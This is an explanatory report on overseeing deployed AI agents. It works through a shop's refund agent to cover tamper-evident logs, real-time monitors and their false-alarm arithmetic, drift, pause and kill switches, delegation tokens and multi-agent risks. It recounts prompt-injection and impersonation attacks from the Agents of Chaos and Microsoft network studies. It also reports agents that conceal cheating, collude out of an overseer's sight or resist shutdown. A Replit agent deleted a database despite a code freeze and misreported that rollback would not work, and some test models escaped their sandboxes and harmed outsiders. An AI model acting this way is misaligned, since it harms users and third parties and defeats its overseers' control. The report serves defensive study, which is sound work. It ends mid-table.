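The log should record the versions of the model and the returns policy in use at the time. Without them, nobody could tell whether a run of odd refunds began with a new model or a new policy. The log should also store each new piece of input only once. If every step added the same amount of text, saving the model's whole input at each step would take about 20 times as much space for a 40-step case.

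The agent's stated reason is the weakest evidence in a log entry. Casper and Mindermann cite research by Anthropic suggesting that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating in tests when asked. A stated reason can still suggest where to look, but the payment company's receipt is much better evidence that money was sent.

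A shop that buys its agent may not get a log this good. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that began with grants from large technology companies, found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring. Before signing a contract, the shop could ask for sample logs and check whether its staff can reconstruct ten cases from them.

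Software can do part of the investigation if the log is good. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, a tool that locates the step where an agent went wrong and keeps an auditable log of the evidence. It was 23.6 percentage points more accurate at finding that step than prompting a language model. Investigators should treat the step it picks as a lead and check the entries around it.

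### Protecting the record

The scaffolding should write the log to a place where the agent can add entries only through the scaffolding and can never edit them. To reveal later changes by anyone else, the software can link the entries with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text, and changing even one character produces a different code. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

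hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If an employee changed a £48 refund to £18 in entry 5,000, that entry would no longer match its hash. Recomputing the hash would break the link to entry 5,001, so the employee would have to recompute every later hash too. The shop should send the latest hash to an outside party every hour so that nobody inside can rebuild the whole chain unnoticed.

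"Tamper-evident" describes such logs more accurately than "tamper-proof", the term Casper and Mindermann use for a similar scheme from IBM. The chain reveals changes made to an entry after the software wrote it, but not whether the entry was wrong to begin with or whether the software failed to write one. To catch those errors, the shop needs an independent source. If its log lists 6,000 refunds for the day and the payment company lists 6,003, someone has to find out where the other three came from.

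The log can also leak private data. The shop limited its agent to one customer's record at a time, but the log collects names, addresses and photographs from 10,000 cases a day in one place. Casper and Mindermann note that Google's approach to agent security treats logs as a target for attackers and requires separate protection for them. The shop can leave out full card numbers, restrict who may read the log and record each time someone reads it.

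The shop should also delete personal data when it no longer needs them, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody may change. One solution is to keep the personal data in a separate store and put only their hash in the log's chain. The shop can then delete the data without breaking the chain. Someone could still recover a phone number from its hash by trying every possible number, so the software should mix a long random value into the hash and delete that value along with the data. Deleting or hiding data makes old cases harder to investigate, so the shop has to choose a retention period that covers most complaints.

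### Records for investigators, explanations for customers

Casper and Mindermann treat auditability and legibility as separate principles. Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct what the agent did, and legibility means that the people concerned can understand it. For example, a customer whose refund claim fails needs a short explanation, such as "We refused this refund because the lamp arrived 45 days ago and our limit is 30 days. Reply to this email if the date is wrong", rather than 40 log entries.

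A log can be complete but too hard to read. If the agent instead explains a refusal from memory of the case, it may give a clear, plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. The shop can reduce this risk by having ordinary software fill in the delivery date and the rule from the log. Staff could also compare 50 randomly chosen explanations a week with the underlying log entries.

Casper and Mindermann describe a proposed format, the Minimal Explanation Packet, that combines a summary of the agent's plan, each tool's inputs and outputs, and indicators of whether the agent followed policy. This would suit the shop's staff when they take over a case, but it is far too much for the customer, who mainly needs to know which fact decided the case and to have a way to challenge it.

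### Catching failures as they happen

Reviewing an agent's logs a week later is too late to stop a wrong payment. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in 2025, proposes automated systems that monitor an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or pass the problem to a person. Staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub co-wrote it with academics and policy researchers. The paper recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches every failure.

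Before an agent acts, software can check the proposed tool call against facts it can look up. If the agent tries to refund £60 for a £32 lamp, the software blocks the payment and returns the reason.

During an action, the software checks for signs that something has gone wrong. Suppose the payment company's system stops responding after the agent sends a refund. The refund may already have gone through, so sending it again could pay the customer twice. The scaffolding can prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference, provided the payment company ignores repeats with the same reference.

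Checks across several steps can find problems that are not visible in any single action. For example, the agent might refund a lamp and then issue a voucher for the same lamp, or ask the courier the same question 25 times. The monitor could also detect thirty refunds to one card, but only if it compares cases as well as steps within a case.

Casper and Mindermann summarise the scheme's three responses as stopping, escalating to a person and retrying with a revised plan. A retry suits a simple error that has not yet had any effect, such as the £60 refund. The shop should allow only one or two retries, since a dishonest customer's hidden instructions might succeed on a later attempt. Escalation works only if someone is available, so at three in the morning the refund should wait for staff, and the software must not treat their silence as approval.

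Partnership on AI uses three factors to decide how much monitoring an agent needs:

- **Stakes** are high if the agent handles sensitive data, for example, or works in an area that affects people's health or safety. Scheduling and summarising are low-stakes.
- **Reversibility** is low for financial transactions, deletions and messages, and higher for work in a sandbox.
- **Affordances** are what the agent's design lets it do. Choosing and chaining its own tools, planning at length and remembering earlier sessions all make subtle failures more likely.

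The refund agent has access to addresses and payments, and it can't take back an email it has sent. The shop has limited what it can do by giving it a short list of tools and no lasting memory, but it still needs close monitoring. An agent that drafts product descriptions for staff to edit may need only an occasional spot check. These categories are broad, though. Financial transactions include both a £5 refund and a £50,000 transfer, so the shop also has to consider the size and number of the payments.

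Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, so a deployer might reasonably ask whether to spend the money on firm limits instead. Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that setting limits requires predicting the failures, while monitoring is meant to catch the ones you can't predict. This is a good argument for monitoring, but monitors can also depend on prediction. A rule that looks for duplicate vouchers will find only duplicate vouchers. A deployer therefore also needs some checks that look for anything unusual, though these tend to raise false alarms.

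Even specialists have been late to add real-time monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute began monitoring its own tests in real time and tightened controls on internet access after agents in a cybersecurity test took action against real people.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose that 10 of the refund agent's 400,000 daily tool calls are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. It sounds accurate, but in a day it produces

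- real alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false alarms: 0.01 × 399,990 ≈ 4,000

Only about one alarm in 445 is real. Checking every alarm for 30 seconds would take 33 hours of staff time a day, and the staff would soon expect every alarm to be false. If they recognised real alarms only as often as Anthropic's testers refused planted commands, they would catch about one of the nine real alarms each day.

A monitor that caught all ten harmful calls would help little, because staff would still have 4,000 false alarms to review. The 1% false-alarm rate causes nearly all the trouble. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only nine harmless calls a day, or about one in 44,000.

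Most tool calls only read data, so the shop could check just the ones with higher stakes. Suppose the ten harmful calls consist of eight wrong refunds, one email that reveals another customer's address and one look-up of a record the agent had no reason to open. If the monitor is equally accurate on every kind of call, the shop has these options:

| Calls checked | Number a day | Real alarms | False alarms | Staff time |
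|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400,000 | 9 | 4,000 | 33 hours |
| Refunds and emails | 16,000 | 8 | 160 | 1.4 hours |
| Refunds only | 6,000 | 7 | 60 | 34 minutes |

Checking only refunds and emails removes 96% of the false alarms and loses about one real one. That is a good trade for the shop, but it must then rely on the agent's per-case access limits to prevent improper look-ups.

Another option is to have a slower, more careful model review the alarms before people do. If it kept 95% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones, the 4,009 alarms from checking everything would shrink to about 89, eight or nine of them real. This calculation assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated.

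Lightweight monitors can also help. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested monitors that take microseconds per step and learn only from healthy runs, so nobody has to list the possible failures in advance. They add up small departures from normal in the observable data about each step and raise an alarm when the total gets too high. On 2,823 runs, they detected 71% of failures with a false-alarm limit of 5%. If 5% of the shop's 10,000 daily cases set off a false alarm, staff would have 500 to check, so a monitor like this would work better as a first filter. The runs used fairly small models, and a more capable agent may fail in ways that look more normal.

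The shop needs to measure its monitor's accuracy on its own cases. It can count false alarms in ordinary work, but there are too few real failures to measure the catch rate, so staff have to plant some in a sandbox. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 planted failures, its true catch rate on failures of that kind could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. It may do worse on failures that nobody thought to plant. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so the measurement also goes out of date.

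### Drift

An agent that passes its tests in March can behave differently in September even if nobody has changed the model. This drift can come from the agent's memory, or from changes in its tools, its customers or the documents it reads. Casper and Mindermann cite work by Shanghai AI Lab on agents that improve through experience, in which particular incidents stored in memory made the agents less safe. A refund agent with a lasting memory might note that customers thank it when it pays and gradually become too generous. The shop's agent starts each case with an empty memory, which rules out drift from memory but not from the other sources.

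For agents that need memory, Casper and Mindermann recommend saving earlier versions of the memory and checking new information before the agent stores it. They also say drift detection must work independently of the agent. For example, an agent that misunderstands a returns policy will report that it is following the policy.

The shop can notice many kinds of drift by counting the agent's approvals each day. If the agent normally approves 60% of 10,000 daily requests, chance alone would keep the number of approvals between about 5,900 and 6,100 on most days. A jump to 6,200 would stand out on the first day. Real demand varies more than this, for instance after a product recall, so staff should look for an innocent explanation before concluding that the agent has drifted.

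Drift that affects a small group takes longer to find. Suppose the agent handles 50 claims a day written in Polish, and its approval rate for them falls from 60% to 50%. In one day the shop would see about 25 approvals instead of 30, a gap that often occurs by chance. After eight days it would see about 200 instead of 240, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The shop would probably never notice the change if it counted only its overall approvals.

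The shop should also compare current figures with those from the period when it approved the agent. If the average refund rose by 1% a week, it would go from £18 to about £30 in a year, and an alarm that compared each week with the one before might never go off.

Once staff notice a change, they need to know whether the agent or its surroundings caused it. They can rerun a few hundred old requests in the sandbox. If the agent decides them as it did before, the customers or the live tools have probably changed. In the earlier example, where the order database began to include tax in its prices, the rerun would show nothing wrong because the sandbox has an old copy of the database. The first clue might be the payment software starting to block refunds larger than the price of the goods.

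### Slowing, pausing, isolating and ending

Shutting the agent down for every alarm would leave the shop without an agent for most of the day. Casper and Mindermann recommend graduated responses and describe IBM's "containment ladder", which begins by limiting the rate of tool calls and ends with a permanent shutdown. The shop's version might have four steps:

| Response | What happens | When to use it |
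|---|---|---|
| Slow | The limit drops from 500 refunds an hour to 50 | Refunds rise and nobody knows why |
| Pause | All payments wait, and the agent can resume later | Staff find several similar mistakes |
| Isolate | The agent loses access to payments and customer records, but its machine keeps running for investigators | An attacker seems to be steering the agent |
| End | Every copy shuts down, and staff take over its cases | The agent keeps acting after a pause, or nobody understands what it is doing |

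Weak evidence can justify a mild response. Suppose a one-hour pause costs the shop £200 in staff time and complaints, while a fault at the full rate could cost £25,000 in that hour. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above

200 ÷ 25,000 = 0.8%

The shop should pause the agent when an alarm points to a general fault, even if such alarms are usually false. If the alarm is about a single £20 refund, the shop can hold that refund and let the agent carry on with the rest. Shutting the agent down permanently requires stronger evidence, because staff would have to take over thousands of cases.

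Pausing an agent partway through a case can do harm. If the agent has told a customer that money is on its way but has not yet sent it, a pause leaves staff with a broken promise. The scaffolding should finish or cancel the current action before pausing the agent, unless that action is the reason for the pause.

Recording, monitoring and stopping an agent don't work if they depend on the agent's cooperation. A typed instruction to stop is only more text for the model to read, and the agent that was deleting a safety researcher's emails continued after receiving one. An agent stuck in a loop may not read the instruction at all. Casper and Mindermann add that a sufficiently capable agent might resist shutdown to preserve its goals. They want developers to build the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, as a system-level control that the agent can't change. Guidance from Singapore's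 government similarly recommends running it on a separate control system.

In the shop, this could be a switch that cancels the agent's credentials in the payment software. It would work even if the agent's machine had frozen. The shop should test it during a quiet hour and measure how long payments continue after someone presses it. If they continue for five minutes, the agent could still send about 42 refunds, worth up to £2,100 in total. The night staff also need permission to use the switch without first finding a manager.

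### What rollback cannot undo

Stopping an agent does not undo its earlier actions. Casper and Mindermann describe a proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. If an agent wrongly approved the return of a lamp, the group might include marking the order as returned, adding the lamp to the stock count and writing a note on the case. Reversing all three keeps the shop's records consistent. If staff reversed only the first, the stock count would still include a lamp that the customer has.

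Restoring the whole database to its state before the fault is simpler, but it also erases valid changes made since then. If the fault began two hours ago, the shop would lose the correct decisions on several hundred other requests and any orders customers placed in that time.

Rolling back the shop's own systems cannot unsend an email or recover money already paid out. Once the two-hour hold on a refund ends, the shop has to ask the customer or the payment company to return the money, and either may refuse.

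A careless rollback can cause new losses. Suppose the shop restores its database to its state at noon, but the agent paid 900 refunds between noon and two o'clock. The restored database lists those requests as unpaid, so the agent may pay them again when it restarts. Before restarting it, staff should compare the database with the payment company's records and mark every refund that has already gone out. Investigating the fault and telling the people affected are part of the shop's response to the incident.

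## Managing agents that act for others and with each other

Suppose the shop's payment company replaces its ordinary software with an agent. The shop's refund agent now has to ask the payment agent to send the money, and the payment agent has to establish who is asking and how much they may ask for. A line of code used to enforce the £50 limit by comparing two numbers, but now the limit holds only if the payment company's side can check it.

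### Acting on behalf of a person, not as that person

Giving the refund agent a supervisor's username and password would be the quickest way to connect the two agents, but it would let the refund agent do anything the supervisor can do, including deleting accounts. The payment company's log would show a supervisor paying 6,000 refunds a day, with no sign of which ones the supervisor made. If the agent went wrong, the shop couldn't revoke its access without locking out the supervisor too.

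NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency, describes sharing passwords with agents as a common pattern that leaves gaps in accountability. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in to online services, adds that services often log an agent's action as if the user had taken it. Both recommend giving the agent its own identity and a credential that shows whose authority it is using. The log can then record both who granted the authority and which agent used it.

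Giving an agent a separate identity can also show the other party what the agent can't do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video that it can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the login had identified the agent as text-only, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

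Customers' own agents are harder to manage because a customer may give a shopping agent their password for the shop, which then has no easy way to distinguish the agent from the customer. NIST expects customers to keep sharing passwords until the secure way to give an agent access is also the easy way.

### Following one refund

South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one service with an account from another, or allow a calendar app to read their flight bookings. Their design uses three tokens, which are short digital documents with signatures that other parties can check:

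- The **ID token** identifies the person.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The **delegation token**, which the person signs, refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the person has withdrawn it.

In the shop, a customer can't authorise a refund, because the money belongs to the shop. The customer's login only establishes whose orders the agent may discuss. The shop has to delegate the power to pay, and its credentials for a £32 lamp might look like this:

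| Hand-off | Who issues the credential | What it permits | When it expires | What the receiver can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to refund agent | The shop's login service | Asking about the customer's own orders | After 30 minutes | Someone logged in to this account |
| Shop to refund agent | The shop's identity server | Reading this order and refunding up to £50 | When the case closes, or after 24 hours | The shop authorised this agent for this case |
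| Refund agent to payment agent | The shop's identity server, at the refund agent's request | One refund of £32 to the card that paid | After five minutes or one use | The shop authorised this exact payment |

The authority narrows at each step. The refund agent can choose any amount up to £50, but the payment agent can make only one payment of £32. If an attacker took over the payment agent, this token would only let them send £32 to the customer who bought the lamp.

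Before the payment goes out, ordinary software at the payment company should make four checks:

1. The signature is the shop's, and nobody has altered the token.
2. The sender holds the secret key that belongs to the refund agent. NIST warns that many tokens in use today work for anyone who gets hold of them.
3. The token has not expired, and nobody has used or cancelled it.
4. The amount and the card match the token.

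None of these checks can establish that the lamp is broken. They also can't detect prompt injection, because a refund agent following a dishonest customer's hidden instructions still has valid tokens. South and colleagues offer a design and a legal analysis rather than an experiment, so the design has no measured failure rate. The tokens record who granted the authority, but it is still legally unsettled who pays when something goes wrong.

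### Where the chain breaks

The OpenID Foundation's paper treats identity as a well-understood problem when one agent uses several tools inside one company, but difficulties begin when agents cross company boundaries or delegate to other agents. *AI Identity* (2026) gives two reasons why it is hard to enforce narrower permissions at each delegation. No widely deployed token format carries a verifiable record of the whole delegation chain, and companies have no shared vocabulary for permissions. What a shop calls "refunds up to £50" may be "standard credit" at a payment company, and software can't tell which is broader.

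South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent should translate a request into precise permissions and send them back for approval. The payment agent might reply "one credit of £32 to the original card for order 8841", and the refund agent or a person would confirm it. This would catch honest misunderstandings, but it wouldn't help if an attacker already controlled the refund agent. The shop's own software should therefore compare the reply with the original limits.

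*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, would require services to validate the entire delegation chain and reject any step that grants more permissions than the delegator had. Cryptography can enforce this limit on permissions. But according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, the initial choice of permissions may still depend on a model. If the model grants permission to spend £500 when £50 was right, later steps can each reduce the amount and still leave it far too high.

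Cancelling permission is also more complicated in a chain. The survey describes VERA, a system that can cancel a single link and leave a shared agent available to anyone with an independent valid path to it. With a similar system, the shop could cut its refund agent off from the payment agent without stopping the accounts department from paying suppliers.

### Privacy and short-lived agents

Chan (2025) argues in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents will need shared external systems, much as the web needs HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. These systems would attribute actions to particular agents and the people behind them, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Casper and Mindermann consider detecting and remedying harm the least mature of these functions.

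Attribution can deter misuse, but it can also help companies track people. If a customer's agent showed the same identifier to a shop, a pharmacy and a bank, the three could combine their records of that customer. South and colleagues warn that even without such an identifier, a sign-in provider such as Google could see which services an agent visits and build a detailed profile of its user.

One remedy is for the provider to give each service a different pseudonym for the same agent. The shop would recognise a returning agent but couldn't match it with the pharmacy's records. However, two shops also couldn't tell that the same agent was cheating them both, and the provider could still see everything. Another remedy is a credential that lets an agent prove one fact, such as that a verified person stands behind it, without revealing who the person is. South and colleagues note that such credentials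 depend less on a central provider but take more work to renew and cancel at scale.

The privacy objection is strong for agents that act for private individuals but much weaker for the shop's refund agent, because customers and payment companies have good reason to know which business they are dealing with. A rule requiring every agent to carry one permanent public identifier would treat both cases alike and reveal more about customers than most refunds require.

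Many agents also exist only briefly. If the shop starts a fresh copy of its agent for each case, it creates 10,000 copies a day. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked whether the data that identify an agent should be temporary or fixed. The shop probably needs both. A fixed identifier for the refund agent as a product lets the payment company build a record of its behaviour, and a temporary identifier for each copy lets investigators find the one that made a particular payment.

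Software can already issue temporary identities automatically. One example in the OpenID Foundation's paper is SPIFFE, a standard that gives programs short-lived identities and replaces them regularly. SPIFFE relies on control of the machines where the programs run, so it works well within the shop but gives an outside company much less assurance. If a customer replies after the case has closed, the shop can issue a new credential, which is safer than leaving thousands of old ones active. NIST is still working on these questions and in October published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

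### How safe agents can fail together

A group of agents can do harm even if each one proves its identity and stays within its permissions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure, miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists network effects among the factors that make them more likely.

In **miscoordination**, agents with compatible goals fail to coordinate their actions. Suppose the shop adds a second agent that sends replacement goods. Both agents read the complaint about the broken lamp, and one refunds the customer while the other sends a new lamp. Each agent made a reasonable decision, and either would have passed a test on its own.

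Conflict arises when agents work for people with different interests. A customer's agent might appeal every refusal 50 times because each appeal takes almost no effort. The shop's agent might then demand more proof from everyone, including customers who write their own messages.

**Collusion** is cooperation between agents that harms someone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* includes the German petrol market as a case study of collusion between algorithms. Two lamp shops' pricing agents could likewise settle on high prices without being told to. Agents might also hide their cooperation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* gives the example of two malicious agents that exchange seemingly innocent posts on a message board while an overseer watches.

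Errors can also spread between agents. If one agent wrongly notes in a shared file that a lamp model is dangerous, every agent that reads the file may start approving refunds for that lamp.

A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. A shared record of settled cases would prevent the double payment for the lamp, but it would also let errors spread from one agent to the next. Restricting communication makes it harder for agents to collude or spread errors, but it makes miscoordination more likely. The shop can get most of the benefit with a narrow channel, such as a field that ordinary software uses to mark an order as settled after a payment.

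### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave among people and other agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a model to messaging, memory and tools. Four agents, called Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, and two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner and its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command. The agents also had email accounts and could rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail.

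The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Many began when someone other than the agent's owner simply asked for something. One researcher accused Ash of violating his privacy, claimed to be short of time and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine unrelated ones. Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number from an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number and the owner's bank details.

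In another case, a researcher who did not own Ash asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It reset its whole email setup instead, after the researcher approved the idea twice, and lost access to its mail. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still on the provider's server.

Shapira and colleagues also report people impersonating an owner, agents passing unsafe practices to each other, and agents spreading defamatory claims within their community. Other attacks failed; for instance, the agents refused to help forge emails.

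The study shows that these failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate how often. The software was at an early stage, and scheduled tasks often failed to start. People initiated most of the agents' actions, so the study reveals less about agents left alone with each other than its setting suggests. The agents also had far more access than a careful deployer would allow. A refund agent that can open only one customer's record couldn't hand over 124 emails. But least privilege would not have solved the whole problem, because the agents had no reliable way to tell whose requests they should obey.

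### Microsoft's network of agents

Agents interacted with each other much more in Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026). The company's researchers attacked an internal platform where more than 100 agents had been active for weeks, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and a timer started them every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and transfer money. The platform had a reputation system, limits on tool use and a 30-minute delay between posts.

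In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a message disguised as a relay game. The instructions were to fetch the private wallet data of the agent's owner, send it back and forward the instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls at the owners' expense.

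In the second attack, the attacker spread a rumour by getting a well-regarded agent to post a false warning about another agent and nudging a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented further evidence. When one agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt", others downvoted that comment.

In the third, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each told the victim about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. Many victims complied. One disclosed whom it had been messaging and summarised the conversations, and another added the attacker's text to its own instructions. Some refused, and one of these replied that agreement among several agents did not prove their authority.

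In the last attack, the attacker used one agent as a go-between, telling it to act as an "onboarding buddy" for another agent and report back. The first agent turned this short instruction into a friendly questionnaire of its own. The second agent had no way to see that the request came from the attacker, and it replied with its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact.

A few agents became more cautious without being told to. One wrote a popular post about privacy, and other agents later used language from the post when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but the researchers had no comparable network without the post, so its effect is uncertain. The rumour also spread through popular posts, so a network can adopt bad habits in the same way.

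Microsoft Research concludes that tests of single agents would miss these failures, which is partly true. Such a test could show that an agent sends wallet data to a stranger who describes the request as a game, but only a test with several agents can show how far the message travels and whether it comes back. The study covers one platform and reports individual attacks rather than success rates over repeated trials.

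The results from the network also don't show whether better models would solve the problem. Microsoft points out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in an earlier simulated marketplace, while GPT-5 struggled in the network. But the network contained only OpenAI's models, so the difference could come from the model or the setting.

### How far a message spreads

A simple calculation relates the weakness of one agent to the danger for a network. Suppose an agent that obeys a malicious message forwards it to k others, and each of those obeys with probability p. Each compromised agent then compromises on average

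R = k × p

further agents. If R is below 1, the attack dies out after reaching about 1 ÷ (1 − R) agents on average. If R is above 1, it can keep growing until it runs out of agents. With three messages per agent, a 30% chance of obeying gives R = 0.9 and about ten compromised agents. A 40% chance gives R = 1.2, and the attack can spread through the whole network.

The relay game sent only one message at a time, so the message could travel between agents but not multiply. Even so, six agents in a row obeyed, which would have less than a 5% chance of happening if each agent obeyed less than about 61% of the time. That figure assumes that the six behaved independently and that the researchers did not pick an unusually successful run.

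In the large contest that used only hidden instructions, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. At those rates, each compromised agent would have to message between 12 and 200 others for an attack to keep growing. Fewer would probably be enough if all the agents use the same model, because the rates are averages over many different messages, most of which failed, while a message that spreads has already worked at least once and will probably work on the next agent too.

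### Five checkers with one blind spot

The same weakness can defeat agents that check each other's work. Suppose the shop has five agents review every refund, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five miss the same wrong refund is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 0.001%

If all five checkers use the same model and misread the same clause of the returns policy, they miss the same 10% of wrong refunds, and the last four catch nothing that the first missed. With 100 wrong refunds a day, five independent checkers would let one through about every three years, while five identical ones would let through ten a day.

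Real checkers probably fall in between, but even a small shared weakness matters a lot. Suppose 1% of wrong refunds get past every checker, and each checker misses about 9.1% of the others at random. Each checker still misses about 10% overall.

| Number of checkers | Missed if fully independent | Missed with a 1% shared blind spot | Missed if identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
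| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% | 10% |

With the small shared blind spot, five checkers miss about 1,000 times as many wrong refunds as in the first calculation. Adding checkers beyond the third costs money but catches almost no additional wrong refunds.

The shop can estimate the overlap by planting 1,000 wrong refunds in a sandbox. If two checkers each miss 100 and their errors are independent, about ten refunds will get past both. If 60 get past both, the second checker catches only 40 of the 100 that the first misses, instead of about 90. The shop would then do better to replace the second checker with something that works differently, such as ordinary code that compares amounts or a person who reviews a sample. A model from another company may also help, but less than the shop might hope, because attacks that work on one model often work on others.

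The three false auditors on Microsoft's platform exploited a similar mistake. One attacker controlled all three accounts, but the victims treated them as independent witnesses who agreed. Credentials that tie each account to a verified person or company would make this attack harder, provided that agents check who owns the accounts as well as how many there are.

### Limits on groups of agents

An agent that can start other agents may create far more of them than anyone expects. If each agent can start three others, and the chain can go four levels deep, one agent can lead to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 others. Limiting the chain to two levels reduces the total to 12, while keeping four levels but limiting each agent to two sub-agents reduces it to 30. The original agent and all the agents that result from it should share one budget, just as copies of the refund agent should share one count. *Rethinking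 Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system, Bounded Agents, that tracks budgets and past actions across a session and rejects forbidden combinations.

The evidence for different limits varies a great deal:

| Limit | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each agent's actions | Ended the relay game in Microsoft Research's test | All six agents had already leaked data |
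| Cap on how often a message can pass between agents | A proposal by Microsoft Research, with no reported test | One go-between was enough to obtain medical details |
| Cap on sub-agents and delegation depth | Arithmetic, and an option in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* | Each permitted agent can still do harm |
| Separate contexts, so that one agent's untrusted text can't become another's instructions | An experiment in which attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.0% | False information can still pass as data |
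| Testing agents together | Exposed new failures in Microsoft Research's network | Agents that belong to strangers |

Separating contexts has the best support, which comes from the earlier test of CaMeL with several agents. However, running CaMeL separately in each agent achieved nearly all of the reduction. The test was done in a laboratory with a fixed set of attacks, so a determined attacker might do better.

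Whether a cap on forwarding works depends on where the count is kept. In the go-between attack, the first agent wrote a new message, so a counter inside the original text would have been lost. The platform has to attach the count itself and carry it over whenever a message an agent received leads it to write to someone. This is difficult because an agent may read ten messages before it writes one, and the platform has to work out which of them led to the new message.

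Joint testing also gets harder as the number of agents grows. Ten kinds of agent form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The shop could test its refund, replacement and payment agents together, starting with cases where two of them can act on the same order. It can't test every customer's agent, so it should treat those agents' messages as untrusted.

In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* called for standard agent IDs and registries, tests of agents in groups, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reporting, and incentives such as insurance and liability rules. The memo came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution. There is a good case for automatic containment, because a message can pass through several agents before a person reads the first alert. But it will sometimes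 cut off harmless agents, and the deployer would need people to take over their cases.

The foundation's announcement of the memo gives no number of agents above which a group would need extra safeguards. Agent count would be a poor threshold by itself, because a hundred agents that can only read a timetable are less dangerous than three that can move money. A better measure might be R, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. A deployer could estimate R by releasing harmless test messages in a sandbox, and could hold back any network with an estimate close to 1. This test would not detect collusion, though, because two pricing agents can keep lamp prices high without exchanging messages.

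## Preparing for and responding to agent incidents

Some failures will get past every cap, monitor and test. When one does, someone has to decide within minutes what to stop and within days what to tell the people affected. Several AI companies faced these decisions in 2025 and 2026, and their accounts show how agent incidents begin and how long they can go unnoticed.

### The deleted database at Replit

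In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and it restored the data.

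The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent had permission to write to the live database, and no software outside the model blocked those writes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Lemkin recovered his records only because he didn't rely on what the agent told him he could undo.

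### Models that got out of their tests

The incidents of summer 2026 harmed outsiders. The first was the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's models had escaped from their isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, in records it had missed in the first search.

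In all four, Anthropic had given the model a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard security test in which the model must break into a machine and find secret information. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises, and the error arose from a misunderstanding between the two companies.

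| Model | What it did | Whom it harmed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
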